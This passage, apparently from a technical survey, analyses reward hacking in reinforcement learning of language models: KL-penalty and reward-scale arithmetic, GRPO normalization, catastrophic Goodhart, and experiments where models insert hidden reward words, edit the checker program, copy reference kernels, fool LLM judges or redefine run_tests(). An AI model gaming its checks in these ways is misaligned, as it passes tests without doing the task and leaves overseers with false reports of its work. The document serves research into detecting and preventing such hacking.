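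With noise-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy under best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. When random noise changed a third of the labels, the √(log M) line explained about 95% or 96% for the two smaller proxies.

The data distinguish √(log M) from log M less clearly. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation when labels were noiseless and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when they were noisy. Over this range of M, a plot of one function against the other departs from a straight line by at most about 4% of the total rise, so ten points can hardly distinguish them. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better by a statistically reliable margin when labels were noiseless. The experiment strongly supports slow, roughly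 logarithmic growth and gives weaker support to the square root.

As a practical rule, the KL budget K should grow in step with log(pM). Ten times as much data then supports log 10, or about 2.3, more nats of KL divergence, whatever the value of p. In best-of-n sampling, where KL divergence is close to log n − 1, ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from ten times as many answers. The return is modest, since raising K from 10 to 12.3 nats raises √K by only 11%.

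The 2.3 nats figure is optimistic because it comes from the upper bound. The guaranteed gain grows with log √M, which supports only about 1.15 nats for each tenfold increase in M. The fits don't show which figure is closer, because they describe the height of the peak and not the KL divergence at which it occurs. The rule also gives only the change in the budget, so a developer still needs one earlier run to know the starting budget.

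### Estimating the curve from the starting model

A developer with a new reward model may have no earlier runs to fit a curve to. Some recent methods instead estimate the curve from answers the starting model gives before training.

For best-of-n sampling this works in principle, since the method only selects among such answers. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present HedgeTune, an algorithm that takes answers with both proxy and true scores and finds the n with the highest average true reward. They also state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, this average changes direction at most once as n grows. That holds if true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score rises, but not in general. Suppose the good answers are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and those in the top 1%, and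 all others are bad. The chance of picking a good answer rises from 41% at n = 1 to 63% at n = 3, falls to 29% at n = 25 and reaches 95% at n = 300, so a developer who stopped at the first fall would stop far too early.

Tasks with right and wrong answers allow a simpler estimate. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider proxy scores that follow one normal distribution for correct answers and another for incorrect ones. Even if correct answers score higher on average, the very highest scores in a large sample will belong to incorrect answers if those scores are more spread out. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

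n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, this is about 260 answers. Lowering the larger standard deviation to 1.2 raises the number to about 268,000, so a developer would need very accurate estimates of both standard deviations.

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) forecasts, before any optimization, how much human ratings will rise. Its formula, A√KL + B × KL, is the best-of-n formula with A replacing α and B replacing −β. A is √2 times the covariance between human rating and proxy score, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy score. B corrects for the quality of answers with extreme proxy scores. Both are calculated from a sample of answers that people have rated more than once.

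In four sets of ratings, the average forecast error at a KL divergence of 0.10 nats was between 4% and 17% of the actual gain. But Choi and colleagues checked the forecasts only up to 0.10 nats, and even choosing the better of two answers usually exceeds that. They also trained a model with DPO and measured the result with a separate reward model. The gain was 0.021, about half of what ideal reweighting would have given at the same KL divergence, and the forecast missed it by 0.017 on average.

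Extending such forecasts to stronger optimization is hard because the outcome increasingly depends on a few very high-scoring answers. In the analysis in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a proxy that misjudges those answers can look acceptable at low KL divergence, but quality collapses as the divergence grows. A proxy that ranks the top 10% correctly soon approaches the best possible curve, even if it misjudges all the rest.

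The starting model rarely produces the answers that matter most. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) used a small number of true labels to correct a language model used as the proxy. When they labelled typical answers from the starting model, optimizing against the corrected proxy still led to reward hacking, both in writing clinical notes and in a test of sycophancy. The labels helped when the researchers instead chose answers that a model optimized against the original proxy would give, with extra weight on the rarer ones. Getting such answers can require a pilot run.

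### From KL divergence to a training run

Even a correct formula gives the peak as a KL divergence in nats, which developers don't set directly in a reinforcement learning run. It depends on the learning rate, the number of steps, λ and the tasks. In the runs by Gao and colleagues without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At that rate, a run that had drifted 5 nats by step 100 would reach a peak at 20 nats around step 200. But a developer can measure the drift at step 100 only in a pilot run or the main run itself.

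A budget in nats also doesn't carry over between optimization methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, partly because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the true reward. Aouad and colleagues tested their law only with best-of-n sampling and reweighting, so their experiments don't show whether 2.3 nats is the right figure for a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

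Some runs never reach the part of the curve where true reward falls. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps, mostly with λ = 0.005. The proxy reward kept rising while the true reward levelled off, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The drop was 0.067 in an exploratory run with λ = 0.001, and at most 0.007 in single runs with λ = 0.01 and 0.05. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for the plateau. This fits the earlier finding that λ acts like early stopping, since true reward would look flat in a run that settled near the peak.

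Nearly all of this evidence uses a model's score as the true reward. If that score differs from human judgment, a policy can do badly by human standards without any fall in the curve. Gao and colleagues also caution that the trends may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

The laws describe learned reward models, whose errors shrink gradually with size and data. A program that checks code has no parameter count and no preference comparisons, so a developer can't estimate α, β or M for it. A single loophole in the program can cause all of the loss in true reward, and the KL divergence needed to adopt the exploit depends on the baseline hack rate. Always using the exploit took 4.6 nats in the earlier toy example, where the baseline rate was 1%, but it would take at least 13.8 nats at a rate of one in a million. Two runs with the same test program and settings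 could therefore go wrong at very different points if their starting models have different baseline hack rates.

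## When a KL penalty or reward scale limits hacking

The KL coefficient, λ, sets how strongly the training objective penalizes KL divergence. A developer who knows λ, an exploit's baseline hack rate and the extra reward it earns can therefore calculate before a run whether the best policy under that objective would use the exploit.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

A few steps of algebra lead to the formula behind the earlier toy example. For a single prompt, let q(y) be the reference policy's probability of giving answer y, p(y) the trained policy's probability, and r(y) the proxy reward. The objective is

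Σ p(y)r(y) − λ Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)].

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise this total, so adding probability must be worth the same for every answer. That worth is r(y) − λ log[p(y)/q(y)] − λ. Setting it equal to a constant and rearranging gives

p(y) = q(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier. The result is older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use with KL costs to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007.

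Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z. The odds between two answers are then their odds under the reference policy times e^(difference in reward/λ). Suppose an exploit has a baseline rate of q and earns Δ points more than every other answer. It takes up half of the best policy's answers when

λ = Δ ÷ log[(1 − q)/q],

and more than half at any lower λ.

| Baseline rate | λ at which an exploit worth 1 extra point reaches 50% | The same for 100 extra points |
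|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.218 | 21.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.109 | 10.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.072 | 7.2 |

The threshold depends far more on the exploit's payoff than on its rarity. Making the exploit 10,000 times rarer lowers the threshold by a factor of three, while making it 100 times more valuable raises the threshold by a factor of 100. Use of the exploit also rises sharply as λ falls past the threshold. With a baseline rate of one in a million and a payoff of one extra point, the best policy uses the exploit in 6% of answers at λ = 0.09 and in 95% at λ = 0.06. A developer with only a rough estimate of the payoff could easily choose a λ on the wrong side of the threshold.

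### Rescaling the reward

The formula depends only on the ratio of reward to λ, so changing the scale of the rewards can undo a careful choice of λ. A published value of λ is of little use without that scale. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the exploit is again one in a million and worth one extra point. The best policy uses it about seven times in a million. If a developer multiplies all rewards by ten and leaves λ alone, the best policy uses it 99.8% of the time.

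Resetting the reference policy has a similar effect. Some developers periodically replace the frozen reference with the current policy so that the penalty doesn't limit further progress. If each round reaches its best policy, each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/λ). After i rounds, the result is the best policy for a single run with coefficient λ/i, so five rounds at λ = 0.5 are equivalent to one at λ = 0.1.

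The equivalence holds for optimal policies but not for actual training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares resets with a fixed, tuned penalty on summarizing Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the judge. A 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with the fixed penalty. Lowering λ did not close the gap. The paper suggests this is because long training between resets moves the policy away from narrow peaks in the proxy reward, where the reward model tends to be wrong.

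Even without a KL penalty, reward scale can affect learning. In plain gradient ascent, multiplying the rewards by ten makes every update ten times as large, just as a tenfold higher learning rate would. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of this effect.

### What GRPO's division cancels

Standard GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels a uniform rescaling of the reward but also makes the KL penalty's strength vary between tasks. Relative to the original reward, the penalty's weight is its coefficient λ times that standard deviation. In a group of 16 attempts with a pass/fail reward, the standard deviation is 0.5 if eight attempts pass and 0.24 if only one does. The penalty is then about half as strong on the harder task, where the single pass may well be a hack.

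*Kevin* (2025) describes this problem in a model trained to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. An early version with 7 billion parameters often copied the reference implementation or wrapped it in new code. When the model couldn't write a correct kernel, hacked answers were probably the only ones with a positive reward, and normalization reinforced them disproportionately. The developers switched to a more capable starting model with 32 billion parameters. It still hacked at times, so they also gave zero reward to any answer that used the original library's functions.

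The division also doesn't cancel the relative sizes of different rewards. Suppose a group of eight has four wrong answers worth 0, three correct answers worth 1 and one exploit. If the exploit also earns 1, GRPO gives each of the four passing answers a weight of +1 and each wrong answer −1. If the exploit earns 100, its weight rises to +2.65, while each correct answer gets −0.36 and each wrong one −0.39, so training discourages correct answers almost as strongly as wrong ones. Raising the exploit's reward to a million would barely change these weights, because normalization caps the weight of any answer in a group of eight at √7, or about 2.65.

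The weight of a penalty for hacking matters in the same way. *hacktrace* (2026) trains coding models with GRPO on a reward for passing the visible tests, minus a weight times a monitor's estimate that the answer cheats. Cheats made up 95.9% of a 14-billion-parameter model's passing answers without the penalty and 4.0% with a weight of 10. In longer runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, the penalty eliminated cheating at one weight, but at another it did worse than a penalty based on the model's own reports.

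### Exploits that overwhelm the penalty

A KL penalty works poorly against an exploit that is extremely valuable, even if it is also extremely rare. Suppose a policy raises an exploit's probability from one in a million to 10% and shrinks the probabilities of all other answers in proportion. Measured over whole answers, the KL divergence is

0.1 × log(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.999999) ≈ 1.06 nats.

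At λ = 0.1 this costs about 0.11 points of reward. If the exploit earns 100 points more than other answers, the policy gains 10 points on average, so the penalty is trivial. (The square root of the chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues penalized, is about 100 for the same shift.)

Raising λ enough to stop this would also stop most useful learning. Keeping the exploit below 10% of answers requires a λ of at least 8.6. At that setting, training raises the odds of an honest answer by only 12% relative to one that earns one point less.

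In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) take the example to its limit. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and examine how quickly very large values become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Incomes and stock-market returns are often modelled with heavy-tailed distributions. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

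Their proof chooses a high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these answers earns more than t, so the average proxy reward rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × log(1/baseline chance of exceeding t).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. For example, let the chance of a reward above x be 1/x³, and let c be 10:

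| Threshold | Baseline chance of exceeding it | New chance | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

The last policy gives the same kind of answer as the reference policy 999,999 times in a million, so the average true reward hardly changes unless the true reward is also extreme in the remaining case. A larger c gives a larger proxy gain, and a high enough threshold can still make the divergence arbitrarily small. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the proxy reward grows without limit at almost no KL divergence while the true reward gains nothing.

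If the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x) instead, raising the threshold in the same construction doesn't reduce the KL divergence needed. A gain of 10 points requires about 9.9 nats with a threshold of 1,000 and about 10 nats with a threshold of 100,000.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training finds them. For a heavy-tailed reward, Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite at every λ, so there is no best policy to predict. Kwa and colleagues think that a run would more likely end with both a huge reward and a large divergence, and that the effect on true reward would depend on how training proceeds. They are more pessimistic about runs that adjust λ to hold the divergence at a target. Such a policy can use its fixed divergence for better answers, more frequent hacks or more extreme hacks, and with a heavy tail the extreme hacks raise the reward so much that there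 is little incentive to use any of it for quality. They consider this outcome likely but don't prove it.

If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the best policy's average true reward grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

Independence between the proxy's error and true reward is a strong assumption, and errors that average zero are not enough to replace it. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the proxy is exactly right for very good and very bad answers but noisy for those with a true reward between −1 and 1. Strong selection for a high proxy score then picks mostly from the noisy group, so average true reward can't rise above 1. Kwa and colleagues suggest that some dependence between error and true reward explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models seem to have light tails.

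### Testing a reward model for heavy tails

A developer can examine the tails of a reward model's score distribution before reinforcement learning starts. Kwa and colleagues did this for two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, then used Starling to score 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the written answers. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

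But a sample of 16,000 has only a 1.6% chance of including an exploit with a baseline rate of one in a million, so this test would nearly always miss the 100-point exploit above. Kwa and colleagues therefore also took a search algorithm designed to find inputs that break a model's safeguards and used it to look for text that Starling would score highly. The best text scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13.4 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The tests took about 13 hours in total on one graphics processor, a small fraction of the compute a large run needs.

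These results are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in the two models, but they don't rule it out, because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measure the proxy reward, not its error. A light-tailed proxy reward usually means a light-tailed error, but it doesn't show whether the error is independent of the true reward.

Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails. This is harmless in some settings, such as Atari games, where researchers commonly clip score changes to between −1 and 1. But Kwa and colleagues note that clipping would remove a stock-trading agent's incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

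### Accurate reward models can still produce poor policies

A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is an even weaker guarantee. Suppose the reward model is exactly right except for the one-in-a-million exploit, which it overrates by 100 points. Its average error on the reference policy's answers is 0.0001 points, yet at λ = 0.1 the best policy uses the exploit practically every time.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compared a standard reward model with their own design, InfoRM, which compresses each answer into a short list of numbers and discards information that doesn't help predict human preferences. The versions built on Mistral-7B were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons about helpfulness, at 73.7% for the standard model and 73.6% for InfoRM. But when the researchers trained a policy on each without a KL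 penalty, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's helpful answers 75.5% of the time and the standard policy's 8.6% of the time, with ties in the rest.

Accuracy on data from other sources was only a slight hint that the policies would differ. InfoRM scored 72.1% on one such benchmark and the standard model scored 70.0%, but hardly anyone would have expected such different policies from a two-point gap.

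### Pass/fail rewards

A reward that can only be 0 or 1 has no heavy tail, but a policy can still hack it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that the formula for the best policy multiplies the probabilities of an honest solution and a hack by the same e^(1/λ) if both pass, because they earn the same reward. The share of hacks among passing answers to a given task therefore stays the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of λ.

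For example, suppose the reference policy hacks 1% of the time on each of two tasks. It solves the first task honestly 20% of the time and never solves the second honestly.

| λ | Honest passes, first task | Hacks, first task | Hacks, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 40% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 93% | 4.6% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 4.8% | 99.6% |

On the first task, one pass in 21 is a hack in every row. On the second, every pass is a hack, so lowering λ makes a rare exploit the most common answer. In the combined figures, hacks rise from 9% of passes to about half, even though their share of passes stays the same on each task. To forecast with the formula, a developer has to count honest passes and hacks separately for each task.

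The forecast also stops applying when λ is exactly zero. Every policy that always passes then earns the full reward, whatever its mix of honest solutions and hacks, so the objective no longer determines the mix, which depends instead on the path training takes.

Li and colleagues tested this in a model small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. It had about 100,000 parameters and answered each of 64 single-digit multiplication problems with one of 100 two-digit strings. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer but kept the total number of checking errors fixed. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's accepted answers to a typical problem were wrong.

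Without a KL penalty, the share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, with individual runs between 2% and 56%. In that case, GRPO raised the share by 66 percentage points. The results differ because all the problems use the same weights. Training on a problem that rejects a wrong answer makes the model less likely to give that answer on any problem, and training on one that accepts it makes the model more likely to. When the researchers gave every problem its own copy of the model, the pattern disappeared.

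The learning rate also mattered, though it is not in the formula. With one wrong answer accepted everywhere, the hack share rose by 3 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.001 and by 60 at 0.003.

Adding a KL penalty moved the results back towards the forecast, but this did not always improve them. When training had nearly eliminated the wrong answers, raising λ to 0.3 returned the hack share to its starting level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A KL penalty preserves the reference policy's mix of honest solutions and hacks, so it helps only if that mix is better than what training would produce without the penalty.

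The experiment is tiny, and its shared errors are identical strings, whereas a language model can cheat in varied ways. But larger models can also depart from the formula. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle along with the program that checks the solution, which the models could edit. They trained the models first on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which cheated, and then with GRPO. Hacking started near zero but peaked at 80% to 90% in two models. True reward fell as some models abandoned solutions they had previously got right, so a fixed mix of passing answers can't explain the rise. Llama-3.1-8B had the same preparation but hardly hacked.

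### Choosing λ in practice

Coding runs often use a very small λ or none. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains some models without a KL penalty and others at λ = 0.01. The two sets also differ in their starting models and number of attempts per task, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of λ. By the formula, λ = 0.01 offers little protection. If a hack earns one point and failing earns nothing, the best policy hacks more often than it fails whenever the baseline hacking rate is above about 10⁻⁴³.

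Direct comparisons of runs with and without a KL penalty use mathematics problems and chat. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, models of two sizes train on school mathematics. Their reward comes from either a rule that checks the answer and its format or a small language model that acts as a judge. Gradient regularization, an alternative to the KL penalty, steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

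| Reward | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The judge was easy to exploit, and without a penalty the smaller model learned to add brackets and formatting tags that raised its score. The KL penalty prevented a collapse in the larger model. The rule was harder to exploit, and with it the penalty made no difference to the larger model and held back the smaller one. How much a penalty helps depends on how faulty the reward is, and the developer may not know that when choosing λ.

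The same KL penalty weight, λ, can help on one type of prompt and hurt on another within a single run. Miao and colleagues trained policies on an equal mix of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. With a standard reward model based on Llama2-7B, adding a KL penalty cut the policy's losses against InfoRM from 63.6% to 34.9% of comparisons on harmlessness, but raised them from 58.5% to 64.4% on helpfulness. The researchers had picked λ by hand from eight values between 0.0001 and 1.

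They also report a threshold of 0.1 for two other coefficients. One controls how strongly InfoRM compresses each answer, and the other sets the strength of a penalty on answers whose compressed form is far from that of the answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning. In runs with Llama2-7B, signs of hacking appeared late in training when either coefficient was below 0.1 and disappeared at 0.1 and above.

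Miao and colleagues found these thresholds by training at different settings and watching for hacking, so the thresholds are not predictions. They list 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 as candidate values for the compression coefficient, which can locate a threshold only to within a factor of ten. They measured hacking as the share of answers with an unusual compressed form, and the second penalty directly reduces that share whether or not the answers improve. GPT-4's judgments are better evidence, and they also favoured 0.1 for both coefficients. The method does not give the right value for a different model or reward, so a developer would have to repeat the runs to find it.

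## How exploration finds a rare exploit and training amplifies it

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty does not describe how training reaches that policy. A rare exploit first has to appear in a rollout by chance, and it may then take many more training steps to become the dominant behavior.

### The chance of sampling an exploit

If an exploit has a baseline hack rate of p, one rollout misses it with probability 1 − p, and N independent rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one rollout contains it is therefore

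1 − (1 − p)^N.

The last column of the table covers a whole short run, with 100 steps of 128 rollouts each.

| Baseline hack rate | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts | 12,800 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 72% | almost 100% |
| 0.16% | 2.5% | 9.7% | 18.5% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 0.0064% | 0.013% | 1.3% |

If a fraction p of rollouts contain an exploit, it takes about 3/p rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That is roughly 1,900 rollouts when the rate is 0.16% and 3 million when it is one in a million.

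The formula assumes p is fixed and equal for every task. In practice, an exploit may be fairly common on a few tasks and absent from the rest. Its rate can also rise or fall before the run samples it, because training on honest answers changes the model's other behavior.

### Temperature, entropy bonuses and rollouts

A language model samples each word from a list of probabilities. The sampling temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so a higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely. Suppose an exploit begins with a word that has a 1% chance at temperature 1, and a single alternative has the other 99%. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 cuts the exploit word's chance to 0.3%, and raising it to 1.2 increases it to 2.1%. The chance of seeing that word at least once in 16 rollouts is 5% at temperature 0.8, 15% at 1 and 29% at 1.2.

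The effect of temperature compounds when an exploit needs several unlikely choices in a row. With three such choices, the exploit's rate is one in 31 million at a temperature of 0.8, one in a million at 1 and one in 104,000 at 1.2. But a high temperature also makes mistakes more likely, and one wrong word can break an exploit that requires working code.

An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, has no effect on the first batch. Later it slows the policy's drift towards answers that already score well, so the policy can still sample rare ones. It also makes it harder for any single answer to dominate, including an exploit, so its net effect could be to hasten or delay the onset of hacking. Increasing the number of rollouts per task raises N without changing p, and Deng and colleagues found that this can make hacking start earlier.

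Few experiments have tested temperature directly. The closest is *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems and rewarded it for confidence in its own answers instead of correctness. The model usually became more confident by writing much shorter answers, and its accuracy eventually fell. Across four versions of the reward, final accuracy was between 12.8% and 13.4% at a temperature of 0.8 and between 11.0% and 12.1% at 1.2. This is weak evidence of how temperature affects the search for a rare exploit, because some runs lasted more than twice as long as others and a model hardly needs to explore to discover that it can write less.

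*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains a model to choose its own temperature but evaluates the method by reasoning performance. No published experiment seems to vary the temperature or an entropy bonus and record when a rare exploit takes over.

### One hidden word

More evidence exists on the baseline hack rate. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments by an AI company in which the exploit is a single word. A 1-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote short texts for 100 training steps, with 128 rollouts per step. Its reward was

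(1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score.

The visible score measured how well the text did what the prompt asked. The hidden score was 1 if the text contained a chosen word and 0 otherwise, and w was its weight. No prompt mentioned the reward for the word, and a program could detect the exploit without error. A run could cost as little as $0.64 and take half an hour.

In one experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. The table gives the share of stories that contained the word before training and the number of training steps until half of the stories contained it. The last two columns are illustrative predictions from simple growth models, not results from Prime Intellect.

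| Word | Baseline rate | Steps to 50% | Logistic model | Square-root model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 37 | 57 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 33 | 41 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 31 | 33 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 24 | 18 (fitted) |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising.

The logistic model assumes that every training step multiplies the odds of using the word by the same factor, e^r. The word then appears in half the stories after

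ln[(1 − p)/p] ÷ r

steps. Doubling the baseline rate of a rare word saves about ln(2)/r steps. Prime Intellect reports that above a rate of about 1%, each doubling saved three to five steps. A saving of four steps gives r ≈ 0.17, which is the value behind the logistic column.

The logistic model is off by only a few steps for "forgotten" and "midnight", but "Tuesday" takes longer than the predicted 37 steps to reach half the stories. Prime Intellect attributes the delay to an early search phase, which takes up most of the time when the baseline rate is low. At Tuesday's baseline rate of 0.16%, the word appears in a batch of 128 stories only about once in five steps. The other steps provide no training signal for the word, so its odds can't grow by a constant factor at each step.

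GRPO's arithmetic gives a more realistic growth rate. In a group where a share m of the rollouts contain the word, and nothing else affects the reward, each of those rollouts gets a weight of √((1 − m)/m). Multiplying by their share gives a total push of √(m(1 − m)). This is 0.5 when half the rollouts contain the word and 0.04 when 0.16% do. If the log of the odds grows in proportion to that push, the time to reach 50% is proportional to

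√((1 − p)/p) − √(p/(1 − p)).

The square-root column uses this formula, scaled to match "midnight". Its predictions are closer for "copper" and "ocean" but still much too fast for "Tuesday". One reason may be that the formula assumes very large groups. Only 2.5% of groups of 16 would contain "Tuesday", and the average push would be about 0.006 instead of 0.04.

How much else changes in the stories may also depend on which word is rewarded. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", nine other words that it tracked changed in frequency by more than five percentage points, including "iron", which rose by 20 points. The model seems to have shifted from fairy tales towards adventure stories. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such changes, because copper keys and copper-coloured leaves already fit in a forest setting.

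The baseline rates are also uncertain. All six are multiples of 1/640 after rounding, which suggests that Prime Intellect estimated them from 640 stories. If so, "Tuesday" appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. One appearance in 640 stories is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%. That uncertainty could explain much of the disorder among the three rare words, but even at 0.004% the logistic model predicts only 58 steps, which is still too few.

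### Is any exploit too rare?

Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that rare hacks are "just slow". The experiment supports this down to a rate of about 0.16%. At that rate, a run of 12,800 rollouts would contain about 20 examples of the exploit even if training never made it more common. At one in a million, the same run would probably contain none, so in practice an exploit can be too rare for a run of a given length to amplify.

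*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes exploits beyond that limit. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on mathematics problems, with language models judging its answers. They knew of 14 families of text patterns that could fool a judge, but the model produced all of them too rarely on its own for reinforcement learning to find them. The researchers had to add examples to an earlier round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning could find any. Even then, a pattern took over in only 12 of 21 such runs on harder problems. Once a pattern took over, it crowded out the others, so the first exploit that a run finds can hide the rest.

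### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Factors other than the baseline rate also mattered. Prime Intellect also rewarded the word "silver" in texts that had to meet a list of checks, such as having exactly five sentences and no commas. It kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same but varied how the visible score counted the checks.

| Visible score | How it behaved | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
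|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest check only | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

Hacking began soonest when the visible task was impossible and latest when the model could steadily improve at it. This is because GRPO gives the small bonus for hacking less weight when the texts in a group also differ in real quality. For example, if eight texts all have a visible score of 1, w is 0.1, and only one text contains "silver", that text earns 1.0 and the others 0.9. It then gets the maximum weight of +2.65. If four of the eight texts instead have a visible score of 0.5, the text with "silver" gets +1.30 when it is one of the better four and −0.64 when it is one of the worse four. If both are equally likely, its average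 weight is +0.33, an eighth of its weight in the first group.

A check that rules out an exploit can therefore backfire. Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", such as "silver". The rule made the visible score harder to raise, and the model turned to the hidden reward even more readily. Training on easy problems first can also make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest a similar reason for this, which is that the hard problems are then concentrated later in training, when few honest solutions compete with the hacks.

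Instructions in the prompt also changed when hacking began. The 1-billion-parameter model took 64 steps to start hacking without instructions, 41 when the prompt told it not to write about metals or metallic colours, and 51 when the prompt allowed it to optimize for any scoring pattern. A 3-billion-parameter version took 66 steps without instructions and 53 with the ban, but didn't hack within 100 steps when it had permission. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely, even though the prompt banned them. A developer could check this with little compute by measuring how often each model writes "silver" under each prompt before training.

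Differences of a few steps in these experiments may be due to chance, since the run without instructions took 64 steps and the seemingly identical one in the table took 58.

Prime Intellect also found that the variance of the hidden reward within a group peaked within two steps of the point where half the texts contained the word. This is expected, because a yes-or-no reward given with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. The exploit is therefore already widespread when the variance peaks.

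### A loophole in programming problems

Writing "silver" takes one word and no understanding of the scoring. Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda built a more realistic environment, one of two in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*. In it, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would check the solution. The model could replace that function by defining its own run_tests(), but this wasn't in the prompt.

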